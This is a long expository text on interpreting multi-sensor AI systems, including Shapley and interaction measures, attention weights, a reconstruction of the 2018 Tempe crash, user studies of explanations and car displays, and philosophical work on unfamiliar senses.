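The team used similar results from separate training scenes to build a map of how reliable each sensor tends to be, given the distance, the direction and the density of lidar points. They then added a layer to existing fusion networks that gives each sensor a weight at every spot, proportional to

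exp(w·F) × S^λ

where F is the sensor's embedding there, S is its reliability on the map, and training sets w and λ. This raised one network's score from 68.5 to 69.6, though 0.3 of the gain came from a version of the layer without the map.

An engineer can inspect the map before the car is on the road and test it against new data, which is impossible with weights that exist only inside a network. But the map supplies only S, and the weight a sensor receives at a given moment also depends on its embedding. The map can therefore show the lidar as more reliable at a spot where the network gives more weight to the camera.

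### Removing a sensor

The most direct test of whether a system relied on a sensor is to remove that sensor and see how much the output changes. Suppose one system reports a person if either the lidar or the camera detects them, and another reports a person only if both do. In the table, 1 means the system reports the person and 0 means it does not.

| | Either sensor suffices | Both sensors required |
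|---|---|---|
| Output with neither sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Output with lidar only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with camera only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Drop after removing one sensor | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each sensor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Removing one sensor at a time can give a misleading picture of which sensor the system relied on. If either sensor is enough on its own, removing one doesn't change the output, so both appear irrelevant, like the torso and legs in the earlier radar model. If the system needs both, each appears fully responsible for the output, because removing either one changes it.

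Shapley values divide the credit sensibly but don't show how the two systems differ. The lidar adds 1 only if it is counted first in the system where either sensor is enough, and only if it is counted second in the system that needs both, so its average is 1/2 in each. A third system that averaged the two detections would also give each sensor 1/2.

The interaction term separates all three. It is

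v(both) − v(lidar) − v(camera) + v(neither)

where v is the output with those sensors available. It is −1 when the sensors can replace each other, +1 when they need each other and 0 when their contributions simply add up. An engineer who reported only the Shapley values could not tell a car that would survive a camera failure from one that would stop detecting people.

*MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a camera-lidar detector kept 85.2% of its mean average precision with the camera completely disabled and 67.3% with the lidar disabled. The losses, 14.8% for the camera and 32.7% for the lidar, add up to less than half of the detector's full performance.

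If the detector would score zero with no sensors, these figures give Shapley values of about 59% for the lidar and 41% for the camera, and an interaction of −52.5%. The sensors could largely replace each other, although the lidar mattered more. However, the detector had been trained with sensors randomly withheld, with a probability of 15%, to prepare it for sensor failures. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes substantial losses when one sensor's data are missing or corrupted in existing systems that merge both sensors' data on a shared overhead grid. The percentages are also averages over a whole test set, so the detection of a particular person could have depended entirely on the camera.

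### What counts as removal

As with single bands and lidar points, the result depends on what replaces the missing data. An all-black image could be a very dark night, and an empty point cloud could be an open road, so a network may treat either as evidence that nobody is there rather than as a lack of evidence. *SHAPE* (2022) adds that when every sensor is set to zero, the network gives one fixed answer that may depend on chance factors in its training, such as its random starting weights. That answer is used to calculate every sensor's Shapley value.

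*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) avoids artificial inputs by training a new predictor for each combination of sensors. This helps a designer decide which sensors to buy. It is less useful for explaining which sensor an existing car relied on, because a network trained without lidar may learn to get from the camera the information that the original network got from the lidar.

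How much credit each sensor gets also depends on how success is measured. *Towards Balanced Multi-Modal Learning in 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2025) combines a camera, lidar, radar and WiFi to locate people's joints. The radar and WiFi predictions were almost the same whatever the person was doing. A constant guess of an average pose can still have a fairly small error, so Shapley values based on error could overstate how much information these sensors provided.

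Systems rarely have more than a handful of sensors, and five sensors have only 32 combinations, so software can usually calculate the Shapley values exactly. *Merit* (2026) does this for a model that decodes a person's attention from brain recordings and four other streams, including gaze and head data. The brain recordings raised accuracy by 19.1 percentage points when used alone, but their Shapley value in one combined model was 10.4 points, probably because the other streams supplied some of the same information.

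Seven versions of the combined model, trained or selected in different ways, had similar accuracies of 70.1 to 72.8%, but the credit for the brain recordings ranged from 7.9 to 12.4 points. Reliance on a sensor therefore depends on the particular trained model, and an engineer would need to measure it again after each retraining.

A sensor can also make a combined system perform worse. Khamaisi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Less is More*, tried to detect people in a living room from disturbances to 72 WiFi links. A model that used one link scored 0.541 and a model that used all 72 scored 0.489, while guessing scores 0.5. Khamaisi and Rodrigues suggest that links that did not cross the occupied parts of the room added noise. But both scores are close to guessing, so they are weak evidence of how much the extra links hurt performance.

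### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Information theory offers another way to describe how sensors overlap. The mutual information I(Y; X), measured in bits, is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Partial information decomposition divides the information that a lidar L and a camera C provide about an output Y into four parts:

I(Y; L, C) = R + U_L + U_C + S

R is redundant information, which either sensor provides. U_L is unique to the lidar, U_C is unique to the camera, and S is synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. The lidar alone provides R + U_L, the camera alone provides R + U_C, and both together provide R + U_L + U_C + S. This gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers also need a definition of redundancy, and they have proposed several.

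If two sensors always agree, all their information is redundant. An alarm that sounds only when the lidar and camera disagree is a simple example of synergy. If each sensor detects something half the time, independently of the other, neither provides any information about the alarm on its own, but together they determine it completely, so the entire one bit of information is synergistic.

In *BioSync*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026) give an example with simulated patients whose outcomes depended partly on a combination of heart and brain signals. Their network, also called BioSync, uses heart, brain, activity and speech data from wearable devices. They scored the network by how often it ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who did not. Removing the heart data lowered this score by 0.074 but hardly changed the score of a simple linear model. The linear model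 could not use the combination, so it did not rely on the heart data even though they contained useful information.

The decomposition cannot replace the interaction term, as the two systems in the table show. One system reports a person if either sensor does, and the other only if both do. If the lidar and camera each detect a person in half of all scenes, independently, each system's output carries 0.81 bits of information. Under a common definition of redundancy, both systems have 0.31 redundant bits, 0.50 synergistic bits and no unique bits. The results match because the decomposition treats "person" and "no person" alike, and swapping those labels throughout turns one rule into the other. The difference between the rules is vital to someone on the road, because if one sensor misses them, only the system that accepts either sensor's report can still detect them.

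### Whether attention weights show reliance

Removing sensors means running the network several times. Some designers instead read the answer from attention weights, which the network calculates anyway. If each sensor j has an embedding, the network computes a transformed version v_j and forms new embeddings

Σ_j α_ij v_j

where α_ij is the weight that sensor i's new embedding gives to sensor j. The weights for each i sum to 1, so they look like shares of a decision.

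Shahbazifar, Zeinalpour-Yazdi and colleagues (2026) present them in that way in *Transparent and Resilient Activity Recognition via Attention-Based Distributed Radar Sensing*. They used recordings from five radars placed around an area where 14 people walked, sat down, fell and performed other activities. A small network at each radar condensed its signal, and an attention layer combined the results. On average, the system correctly identified 88.5% of activities in people it had not been trained on, compared with 85.1% for an earlier network with more than three times as many parameters.

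The team defines the importance of radar j as I(j) = Σ_i α_ij, the total weight it receives, and argues that this measures the radar's contribution without a separate explanation method. To test this, they replaced individual radars' data with zeros or random numbers. Accuracy fell more when they replaced high-importance radars than low-importance ones.

That result supports using the weights to rank the radars, but a radar with a weight of 0.4 did not necessarily contribute 40% of the decision. The network multiplies each weight by a value, v_j, so a weight of 0.4 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.04, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 2 contributes 0.2. A residual connection also adds each radar's original embedding to the attention layer's output, so a radar that received no attention could still influence the answer. Because the radars all observe the same person, replacing one at a time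 may miss information that two of them share.

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before attention was common in sensor fusion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes findings that quite different attention patterns can give nearly identical predictions. It also describes a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who treat attention as one possible explanation that needs testing. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) objects that attention shows where signals go but not whether they decided the outcome. In defense of attention, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) points out that the weights control how much of each input passes through a layer, so they can help predict what happens when an input is removed.

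Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues used BioSync to test whether attention weights show which data a system relies on. In seven sets of simulated patients, the average weights for the four kinds of data stayed between 0.249 and 0.251, although removing each kind had a clearly different effect. In one set, the speech data contained no useful information but still received a weight of 0.250. The rank correlation between weights and removal effects averaged 0.07, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

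BioSync also has a linear branch that bypasses attention, and that branch contributed most to the predictions in those seven sets. When the outcome depended on combinations of signals, the attention branch contributed more, and the correlation rose to 0.40 in a small group of patients and 0.70 in a larger one. Even then, the weights understated the differences between signals. In the larger group, removing speech had less than half the effect of removing the heart data, but their weights were nearly equal, at 0.246 and 0.255.

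The two experiments are compatible, because the networks and data differ. An engineer can use attention weights as a quick guess about which sensor matters, then remove that sensor to check. The same applies to gates, which scale each sensor's embedding before the network combines them. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MMSense*, describe the gate weights for a camera, radar and lidar as each sensor's importance at that moment, but the network then mixes the scaled embeddings in further layers. In *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026), removing the video input from a model that judges sentiment made the video gates close and the audio gates open. The gates evidently responded to the missing input, but this does not show that their values measure how much each input contributes.

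### Reconstructing the Tempe crash

After an accident, investigators have to work out what a system relied on from whatever it recorded. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car had lidar, radar and cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used data from Uber to reconstruct how the system had labelled her:

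| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor credited | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Lidar | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar | Stationary |
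| 2.5 | Bicycle | Lidar | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Lidar | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar | In the car's lane |

The logs and Uber's description of the software explain the wrong path predictions well. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path. The radar had estimated the woman's speed, but 0.4 seconds later the system treated the lidar detection as a new object whose speed it could not determine. If a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough, the software assumed she would travel along her lane, as most traffic does. The system therefore detected her repeatedly but never predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

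By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the woman required harder braking than the software allowed. The software was designed to wait one second in such cases, to guard against false alarms and give the human operator time to act. The operator had been looking down and steered only 0.02 seconds before the collision.

The published timeline does not explain why the lidar labels kept changing. It does not include scores for the competing labels or show which laser points made her look like a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another.

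The timeline also leaves the cameras' role unclear. It lists no camera as the source of a label, but NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system combined all three kinds of sensor and gave priority to some tracking methods and to recent observations. "Lidar" in the timeline may therefore mean that the lidar's track took priority, even if the cameras also contributed. In its analysis, NTSB writes that lidar, radar and camera detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, whereas the timeline lists only the radar at that point. Investigators who watched the forward camera's recording could first see the woman about two seconds before impact, although software might have picked up differences too faint for them to notice.

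The NTSB gives two accounts of why the system never labelled her a pedestrian. One is that she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not take into account. The other treats the failure to identify her as separate from the failure to expect jaywalking. The second fits the description of the software better. The system could label people as pedestrians away from crosswalks and might predict that they would cross if the label persisted, although it did not assume in advance that they would.

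Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time. But Uber had changed several parts of the system by then, so the simulation cannot show which part of the old system caused the wrong labels.

A better test would run the original software on the recorded sensor data with every combination of lidar, radar and cameras, which takes only eight runs. If the labels still alternated with lidar alone, the cause would probably be how the software interpreted the laser points. Rerunning the software without the bicycle's points could then show whether the labels alternated because the woman was pushing a bicycle.

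## What people learn from these explanations

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still teach its readers nothing. Researchers can only find out whether readers learned anything by testing them, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they measure.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a radar detector reports whether a person is beside the road, and an explanation marks the echoes the detector relied on. A tester could measure whether people who have studied such explanations can predict the detector's report for a new echo, notice its errors, or find pedestrians more accurately with its help. Many studies instead ask people how much they trust the system.

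Trust is the easiest outcome to measure, because it only takes a questionnaire. But trust can rise while people's performance falls. Suppose a detector is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without an explanation, people accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they judge its answer correctly in 84 cases. With an explanation, they accept 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and the total drops to 82.

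| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| All answers accepted | 80 | 90 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 82 |

People now catch half as many errors and make two fewer correct decisions, although they accept ten more answers, which looks like a gain in trust.

People can also do well on one of the other outcomes but not another. An engineer who knows that the detector always mistakes bollards for people may predict its output well without being any better at finding people on a radar display. A passenger can catch an error by looking out of the window without knowing why the detector made it.

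### Heatmaps on photographs

Most of the evidence concerns photographs and saliency maps, which are heatmaps showing how much each part of an image contributed to the AI's output. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies that measured people's performance rather than their opinions. Of the 47 studies that compared giving people saliency maps with giving them no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. Some studies are counted more than once because their results differed between conditions. Müller warns that the counts do not show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

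The maps were most useful for discovering that a model relied on something it should not have. People who saw them were more likely to report such a bias and better at predicting the mistakes it caused. They were also less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, although they did not reject it completely.

Maps were much less useful for explaining why a model confuses similar things. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues in which people tried to predict a model's answers. Maps helped when the model had a bias, and when it correctly told apart two very similar kinds of leaf. They did not help when it often confused two similar species of fox. A map shows which parts of an image the model used but not how it used them, and the maps looked almost the same whether the model was right or wrong. The same problem could easily arise with two vehicles that a radar model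 identifies from the same cluster of bright echoes.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the design of these 2022 experiments. The 1,150 participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw a saliency map with each of the first five images, and some saw no map. A third group saw a map of whatever stands out to the eye, which software had calculated without using the model. That group predicted the model's answers less accurately than people who saw no map.

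Maps rarely helped people to classify images themselves. They made no difference with everyday objects, which people recognise anyway, and they did not help with similar dog breeds or bird species. Sometimes they made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In one medical study, maps helped doctors when a disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients too.

The one consistent exception was in learning to tell unfamiliar categories apart, where maps that showed people where to look improved their scores in a later test. Müller suggests that maps help most when the important details are hard to find unaided but easy to see once pointed out.

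### Predicting what a model relies on

An early experiment showed how badly people can misread a saliency map. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed on it. The captions were always correct for one network and often wrong for another. The team then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate how much each relied on the caption rather than the picture.

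Fifty people then looked at saliency maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. For each network and class, at most one of the two mapping methods led people to the right answer.

That result is old and came from two methods and one artificial task, so 52% is not an estimate of how well people read maps today. But the study's design is still valuable because the researchers had independent evidence of what each network relied on. Without that evidence, they could have measured only whether people found the maps convincing.

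In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar examples, half of which the network had got wrong. Some participants saw saliency maps with the examples. All participants received a 50 pence bonus for each correct prediction.

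People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The maps drew people's attention to details that the network was sensitive to, but this helped them little in predicting what it would do with a new photograph.

Researchers have mostly asked different questions in more recent experiments. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated saliency maps from networks trained in three ways. They judged whether each map gave enough information to understand the network's decision and whether it made them trust the answer. These ratings can show which maps people prefer, but a student who finds a map sufficient may still be unable to predict the network's next answer.

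*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to testing understanding. Its 21 participants scored how strongly two features of a sparse autoencoder respond to images, and the researchers could compare these scores with the features' real activations. The features, leafless branches and bodies of water, both had ordinary names, but participants still took 25 minutes on average to score the two. At that pace, one person would need more than 200 hours to work through the 1,024 features of the satellite autoencoders described earlier, so tests with people can cover only a sample of them.

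### Displays in automated cars

Displays for passengers have a different purpose from saliency maps, and researchers usually judge them by how they make people feel. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each took three rides of about four minutes, during which the car announced what was on the road and why it was stopping or moving.

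On one ride, the announcements were vague and called every cyclist, van and motorbike a "vehicle". On the other two, they were specific, and the researchers inserted mistakes such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The mistakes never affected the driving, which was safe on all three rides. The table gives the average ratings on seven-point scales and how often passengers pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe.

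| Announcements | Wrong announcements | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None apparent | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, few mistakes | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, many mistakes | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many mistakes than on either of the other rides. They felt about as safe with vague announcements as with specific ones that contained few mistakes. According to the paper's summary, people felt safer with the specific ones, but the difference was only 0.04 points and was not statistically significant. The vague announcements told people less and could have hidden any number of mistakes.

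The button presses give some indication of whether passengers noticed the mistakes. Even if every press on the worst ride had marked a different mistake, passengers would have marked only about 41% of the mistakes. But Omeiza and colleagues had asked passengers to report their feelings, not to look for errors, so many may have noticed a mistake and not minded.

People could notice mistakes because they could see the road. A passenger who hears "cyclist" and sees a pedestrian knows that the car is wrong. In thick fog, if the car relied only on radar, the passenger couldn't check the announcement, and the same mistake would sound like useful information.

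People with visual impairments already cannot see some of what an AI system can detect with a camera. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) played three videos of the same simulated journey to 35 people, 12 of whom had a visual impairment. The first video had only basic safety sounds, the second added announcements about the car's actions and the route, and the third also described sights and the surroundings at the destination. Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 for the first video, 3.97 for the second and 3.94 for the third.

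Participants' trust depended on how much the car told them, even though the route was the same each time. Their ratings of their own understanding also rose, but the researchers caution that the questionnaire is sensitive to how much information people receive. More announcements did not reassure everyone. One sighted participant worried that the car might not have detected a pedestrian if it didn't announce them promptly.

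In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) followed 74 people over three days. They watched simulated journeys online, most with windscreen graphics that could colour the road users the car had recognised and show their predicted paths and the car's own planned path. Some participants started with an expert design, some made their own, and others rated a series of designs while software adjusted 16 settings to raise the ratings.

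After the first day, about half of the people with graphics kept the same design, while the software continued adjusting it for the rest. In the second group, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over the three days, and mental effort fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale. That group's average usefulness rating was 6.29 out of 7, compared with 4.93 in the other group.

The group's score for "predictability" also rose, from 4.1 to 4.7 out of 5. This doesn't show that people learned to predict the car, because the score came from four questionnaire items about how understandable it seemed, and nobody had to say when it would brake. The software was also designed to raise many of these ratings, so the increases mainly show that it succeeded. Colley, Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures were subjective and that part of the improvement probably came from novelty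 and repeated exposure.

The spoken announcements and windscreen graphics in these three studies presented objects that software had already recognised or that the simulator had supplied, rather than raw sensor data. Passengers can learn from a display of this kind that the car has recognised a person, but not whether that recognition is based on hundreds of laser points or a single weak radar echo.

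### Showing uncertainty

A car could display its uncertainty so that people know when to be careful. The evidence on whether this raises trust is mixed. Colley, Jansen and colleagues describe one experiment in which a simple symbol with human features increased drivers' trust and awareness of the situation. In another, which used abstract bars, drivers took control sooner but trusted the car less. Lower trust can be good if the car is unreliable at that moment.

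*Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ways for an automated car to show pedestrians its confidence. In virtual reality, 26 people crossed a street at night in front of a car that always stopped for them. On some trials, a screen on the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. On others, the car showed no percentage and signalled its confidence by braking unevenly, changing speed more sharply when its confidence was low.

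People gave higher ratings for trust and safety when the car displayed a percentage, and when its confidence was high. But they disagreed about whether they wanted information about its uncertainty. In interviews, 12 said it made them feel safer and 10 said it made them feel less safe. Four mistook the percentage for the car's battery level.

Every trial included some signal of uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. The higher ratings for percentages may also be partly due to the smoother braking on those trials. People thought the car was more confident when it displayed 20% than when it braked unevenly.

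The percentages were also unrelated to the car's reliability, because it stopped every time. Participants who trusted it more when it displayed 90% were responding to the number, and the experiment could not show whether this would help them avoid danger. A test of that would need some cars to fail to stop, and those displaying 20% to fail more often than those displaying 90%. Researchers could then measure whether people waited when facing cars that were not going to stop.

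### Trained analysts and unfamiliar sensors

There are few controlled studies of explanations for people who work with unfamiliar sensor data. Of the 68 studies Müller reviewed, six used medical images and one used sonar images. None used radar, thermal, hyperspectral or gas data. The review also excluded studies of graphs and time series, so it provides no evidence about explanations that highlight part of a spectrum or a gas sensor's curve.

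The sonar study is the closest match to radar, because synthetic aperture sonar is the equivalent of SAR for sound. Saliency maps did not make experts more accurate at identifying mines in the sonar images. Müller also lists the study among those in which maps slowed people down or overloaded them. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment* describes similar tests that compared how well sonar operators classified images with several levels of explanation.

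Medical images also offer some evidence about trained analysts, since radiologists spend years learning to read images made with invisible radiation. Explanation maps usually did not help medical experts classify images. In one study of bone fractures, radiologists with more expertise did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones, while those with less expertise did better with ordinary heatmaps than with colours that stood for "fracture" and "no fracture". An explanation that suits an expert may therefore not suit a beginner, even with the same sensor.

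### How far results from photographs carry over

Some findings from studies with photographs probably apply to any sensor. People can trust an explanation without learning from it, whatever it describes. A map that shows only where a model found its evidence doesn't show what that evidence was, in a radar image or a photograph. The null result with sonar experts is consistent with this, but a single study is weak evidence.

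The benefit for detecting biases may carry over less well. Someone who sees a heatmap highlight the snow behind a wolf can tell at once that the model is using the wrong evidence, but a layperson cannot judge a heatmap over a SAR image that way, as the earlier bridge example showed. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes that only a trained and experienced eye can distinguish the subtle differences between vehicles in radar images. Laypeople would therefore need help interpreting the images before a heatmap could show them a bias. Thermal images should be easier because the shapes in them look familiar.

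Explanations may also help more with unfamiliar sensors than with photographs. People recognise a cat without help, so a map adds little, but an untrained person looking at a radar image has a lot to learn. Learning to read one resembles the tasks with unfamiliar categories, where maps did help. This would apply only if the important details were visible in the display. If the display shows two surfaces in the same brown, a map won't help people see the difference between them.

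People often assume that a model will find a photograph easy if they do, which gives them a reasonable guess at its answer. They may have no such guess with data from other sensors, such as a radar record they cannot read. Without an explanation, they might therefore do worse than the 55.1% in the test by Alqaraawi and colleagues. An explanation could then produce a larger gain and still leave people unable to predict the model reliably.

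### A test of understanding

Researchers could largely settle what people learn from these explanations by having them predict a model's output on new sensor readings. Suppose a radar model answers either "person" or "no person". Analysts would study 40 radar records with the model's answers, and some of them would also receive an explanation of each answer. They would all then predict the model's answers for 60 new records without explanations, since an explanation can give the answer away. For example, if the explanation is a map highlighting parts of the record, analysts might notice that it highlights moving legs only when the model's answer is "person".

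The choice of records matters too. If the model is right 90% of the time, an analyst who ignores it and simply identifies people correctly will predict 90% of its answers. The tester can prevent this by choosing the new records as follows:

| | Model answers "person" | Model answers "no person" |
|---|---|---|
| Person present | 15 records | 15 records |
| No person present | 15 records | 15 records |

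An analyst who always gives the true answer would now score 50%, and so would one who always says "person". The 40 study records should also include many of the model's errors, as the examples in the cat and horse test did. Otherwise the analysts would have little chance to learn when the model fails.

Trained radar analysts are scarce, so each could learn two models, one with explanations and one without. The tester would vary which model came with explanations and which came first. With 60 records, chance typically moves a score by about 6.5 percentage points, and the difference between two scores by about 9. If each analyst were equally good at learning both models, about 21 analysts would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5.6 points, the same as the gain with photographs.

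A third model could come with explanations that belong to other records. Analysts would have as much extra material to look at, but it would not explain the model's answers. If these mismatched explanations helped analysts as much as the real ones did, the gain would have come from something other than the explanations' content, such as spending longer on each record.

The test should also include a program whose rule is already known, such as one that reports a person whenever it detects either a torso or moving legs. The tester would tell some analysts this rule. If these analysts still predicted the program's answers badly, the problem would be that they could not find torsos and legs in the radar display, which no explanation of the rule could fix.

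A tester could use edited records to check whether people understand what would change the program's answer. The tester would remove the torso's echo alone, the legs' echoes alone, and then both, and ask each time whether the program would still report a person. The correct predictions are yes, yes and no. Analysts given an explanation that mentioned only the torso would probably get the first one wrong, so the test can also expose a plausible but incomplete explanation. The leaf and matching green paint described earlier could serve the same purpose for a hyperspectral model.

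Analysts should rate their confidence in each prediction, because people in the caption experiment were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. The analysts could also fill in a trust questionnaire at the end, so that the tester can check whether those who trusted the explanations most were also the ones who had learned to predict the model.

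## Whether people can acquire an unfamiliar sense

A person could learn to predict a radar model's answers without perceiving radar echoes as directly as they perceive sounds or colours. Philosophers disagree about what that person would still lack. Engineers have built devices that deliver new signals through the skin, ears or eyes. Wearers might gain a new kind of experience, a new skill, or only a familiar sensation with a new meaning.

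### Nagel's bat

*What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel, 1974) is the best-known argument that some experiences lie beyond human understanding. It starts from the idea that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. Most bats find their way by sonar, shrieking and using the echoes to judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects. Nagel sees no reason to think that sonar feels like anything people can experience or imagine.

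People can describe bat sonar in outline, as a form of three-dimensional forward perception, but they cannot conceive of how it feels to the bat. Someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by echo learns only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does. Imagining human experience with parts added or removed fails too, because people have only human experience to draw on.

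Nagel's argument about bats does not extend to the objects a bat detects. He gives the example of a Martian scientist without sight, who could understand lightning as a physical event but not how it looks to people. Similarly, people can understand that a radar echo came from 20 metres away without being able to sense radar. The argument would apply to a radar system only if the system had subjective experience.

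Nagel does not treat the limit as absolute. He mentions blind people who detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and suggests that anyone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine what it is like to have a bat's sonar. In *Objective bat phenomenology*, a later reply to a critic, Nagel protests that he never said people could know nothing about what it is like to be a bat.

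Nagel also proposed an objective phenomenology, which would describe experiences in terms that beings incapable of having them could understand. He thought comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use, but that the structure of experience was more promising. For example, a teacher could tell someone blind from birth that orange lies between red and yellow, and that the hues form a circle. A similar description of bat sonar might list which echoes a bat confuses and how finely it distinguishes distances. Nagel expected such descriptions always to leave something out. Researchers can already describe a network in a similar way, by measuring which inputs have similar embeddings.

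### Facts and abilities

In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, the philosopher David Lewis (1983) denies that a person who lacks an experience is missing any information. His example is the taste of Vegemite, a yeast spread. His opponent argues that no lesson in chemistry or physiology could teach people what it tastes like, so tasting it must supply a kind of information that science omits. Lewis replies that tasting it instead gives people the ability to recognise the taste, imagine it and predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lessons cannot provide these abilities, just as they cannot provide the ability to ride a bicycle.

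Lewis illustrates the point with an imaginary machine that has two parts. One stores facts and reasons with them, and the other makes a template of any pattern it is shown so that it can recognise the pattern later. The machine might have a complete description of a pattern but no template for it, because nobody has shown it the pattern. It would then lack an ability or, as Lewis also puts it, information in a usable form.

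A radar engineer could easily know why a walk sounds like a steady note with a rhythm on top and still fail to pick one out in a recording. After hearing 50 walks, they might recognise one immediately without learning any new facts about radar.

Critics doubt that Lewis's reply settles anything. Philosophers usually discuss the example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that we can't tell whether Mary gains only abilities when she first sees red until we have decided whether she also learns a fact. Whether she learns a fact was the original question, so talking about abilities doesn't help answer it.

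Engineers can explain a radar model without resolving this dispute, because the explanation consists of facts about structure and causes, which Nagel agrees people can understand from many points of view. Lewis's abilities matter in practice because someone who can recognize a walk by ear may notice at once that an explanation is wrong, while someone without that ability has to check it piece by piece.

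### Extending a sense, converting a signal and reaching further

Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, compares the way computers extend people's mathematical abilities with the way instruments extend their access to the world. He distinguishes three things an instrument can do. It can extend a sense people already have, as a telescope does. It can convert a signal suited to one sense into a form suited to another, as a sonar screen does by showing echoes as a picture. It can also detect properties that no human sense can, such as the magnetic moment of a particle.

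Many instruments do more than one of these. A compass responds to the earth's magnetic field, which people cannot reliably sense, and converts its direction into the position of a visible needle. A hyperspectral camera extends sight into the infrared, but its software converts the extra bands into visible colours. The last step always uses a sense that people already have. Giving someone access to a new property is therefore easy, but it is much less clear whether long practice can turn that access into a new sense.

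Some researchers think people can acquire an unfamiliar sense. According to the sensorimotor theory of J. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, seeing feels different from hearing because the signals change differently as a person moves. For example, turning the head shifts everything in view, and closing the eyes removes the view but not the sounds. If the theory is right, a person who mastered how an artificial signal changed with their movements should come to have a new kind of experience.

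### A belt that signals north

König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, tested this idea with the feelSpace belt. The belt has 30 small vibrating elements around the waist and uses a compass to vibrate on the side facing north. When the wearer turns left, the vibration moves right around the waist.

Nine people wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks, and a control group of five did not wear one. Both groups spent an average of about an hour and a half a day on outdoor activities such as hiking or cycling, paying attention to how they found their way.

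One wearer said that space was "getting wider and deeper" and now extended beyond what was visible. The wearers' ratings of how well they perceived spatial relations, such as how streets lay relative to one another, rose by about 0.11 points a week on a five-point scale, while the control group's hardly changed. In an earlier analysis of the same people's reports, eight of the nine wearers described a new sense of space, but none of the control group did.

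These reports are hard to interpret because everyone knew who had a belt, and the wearers may have expected it to change their perception. The rating that rose fastest combined two seemingly contradictory statements, that the wearer perceived the signal as vibration and that they perceived it as something different. Its rise therefore does not clearly show that the buzzing had turned into another kind of sensation.

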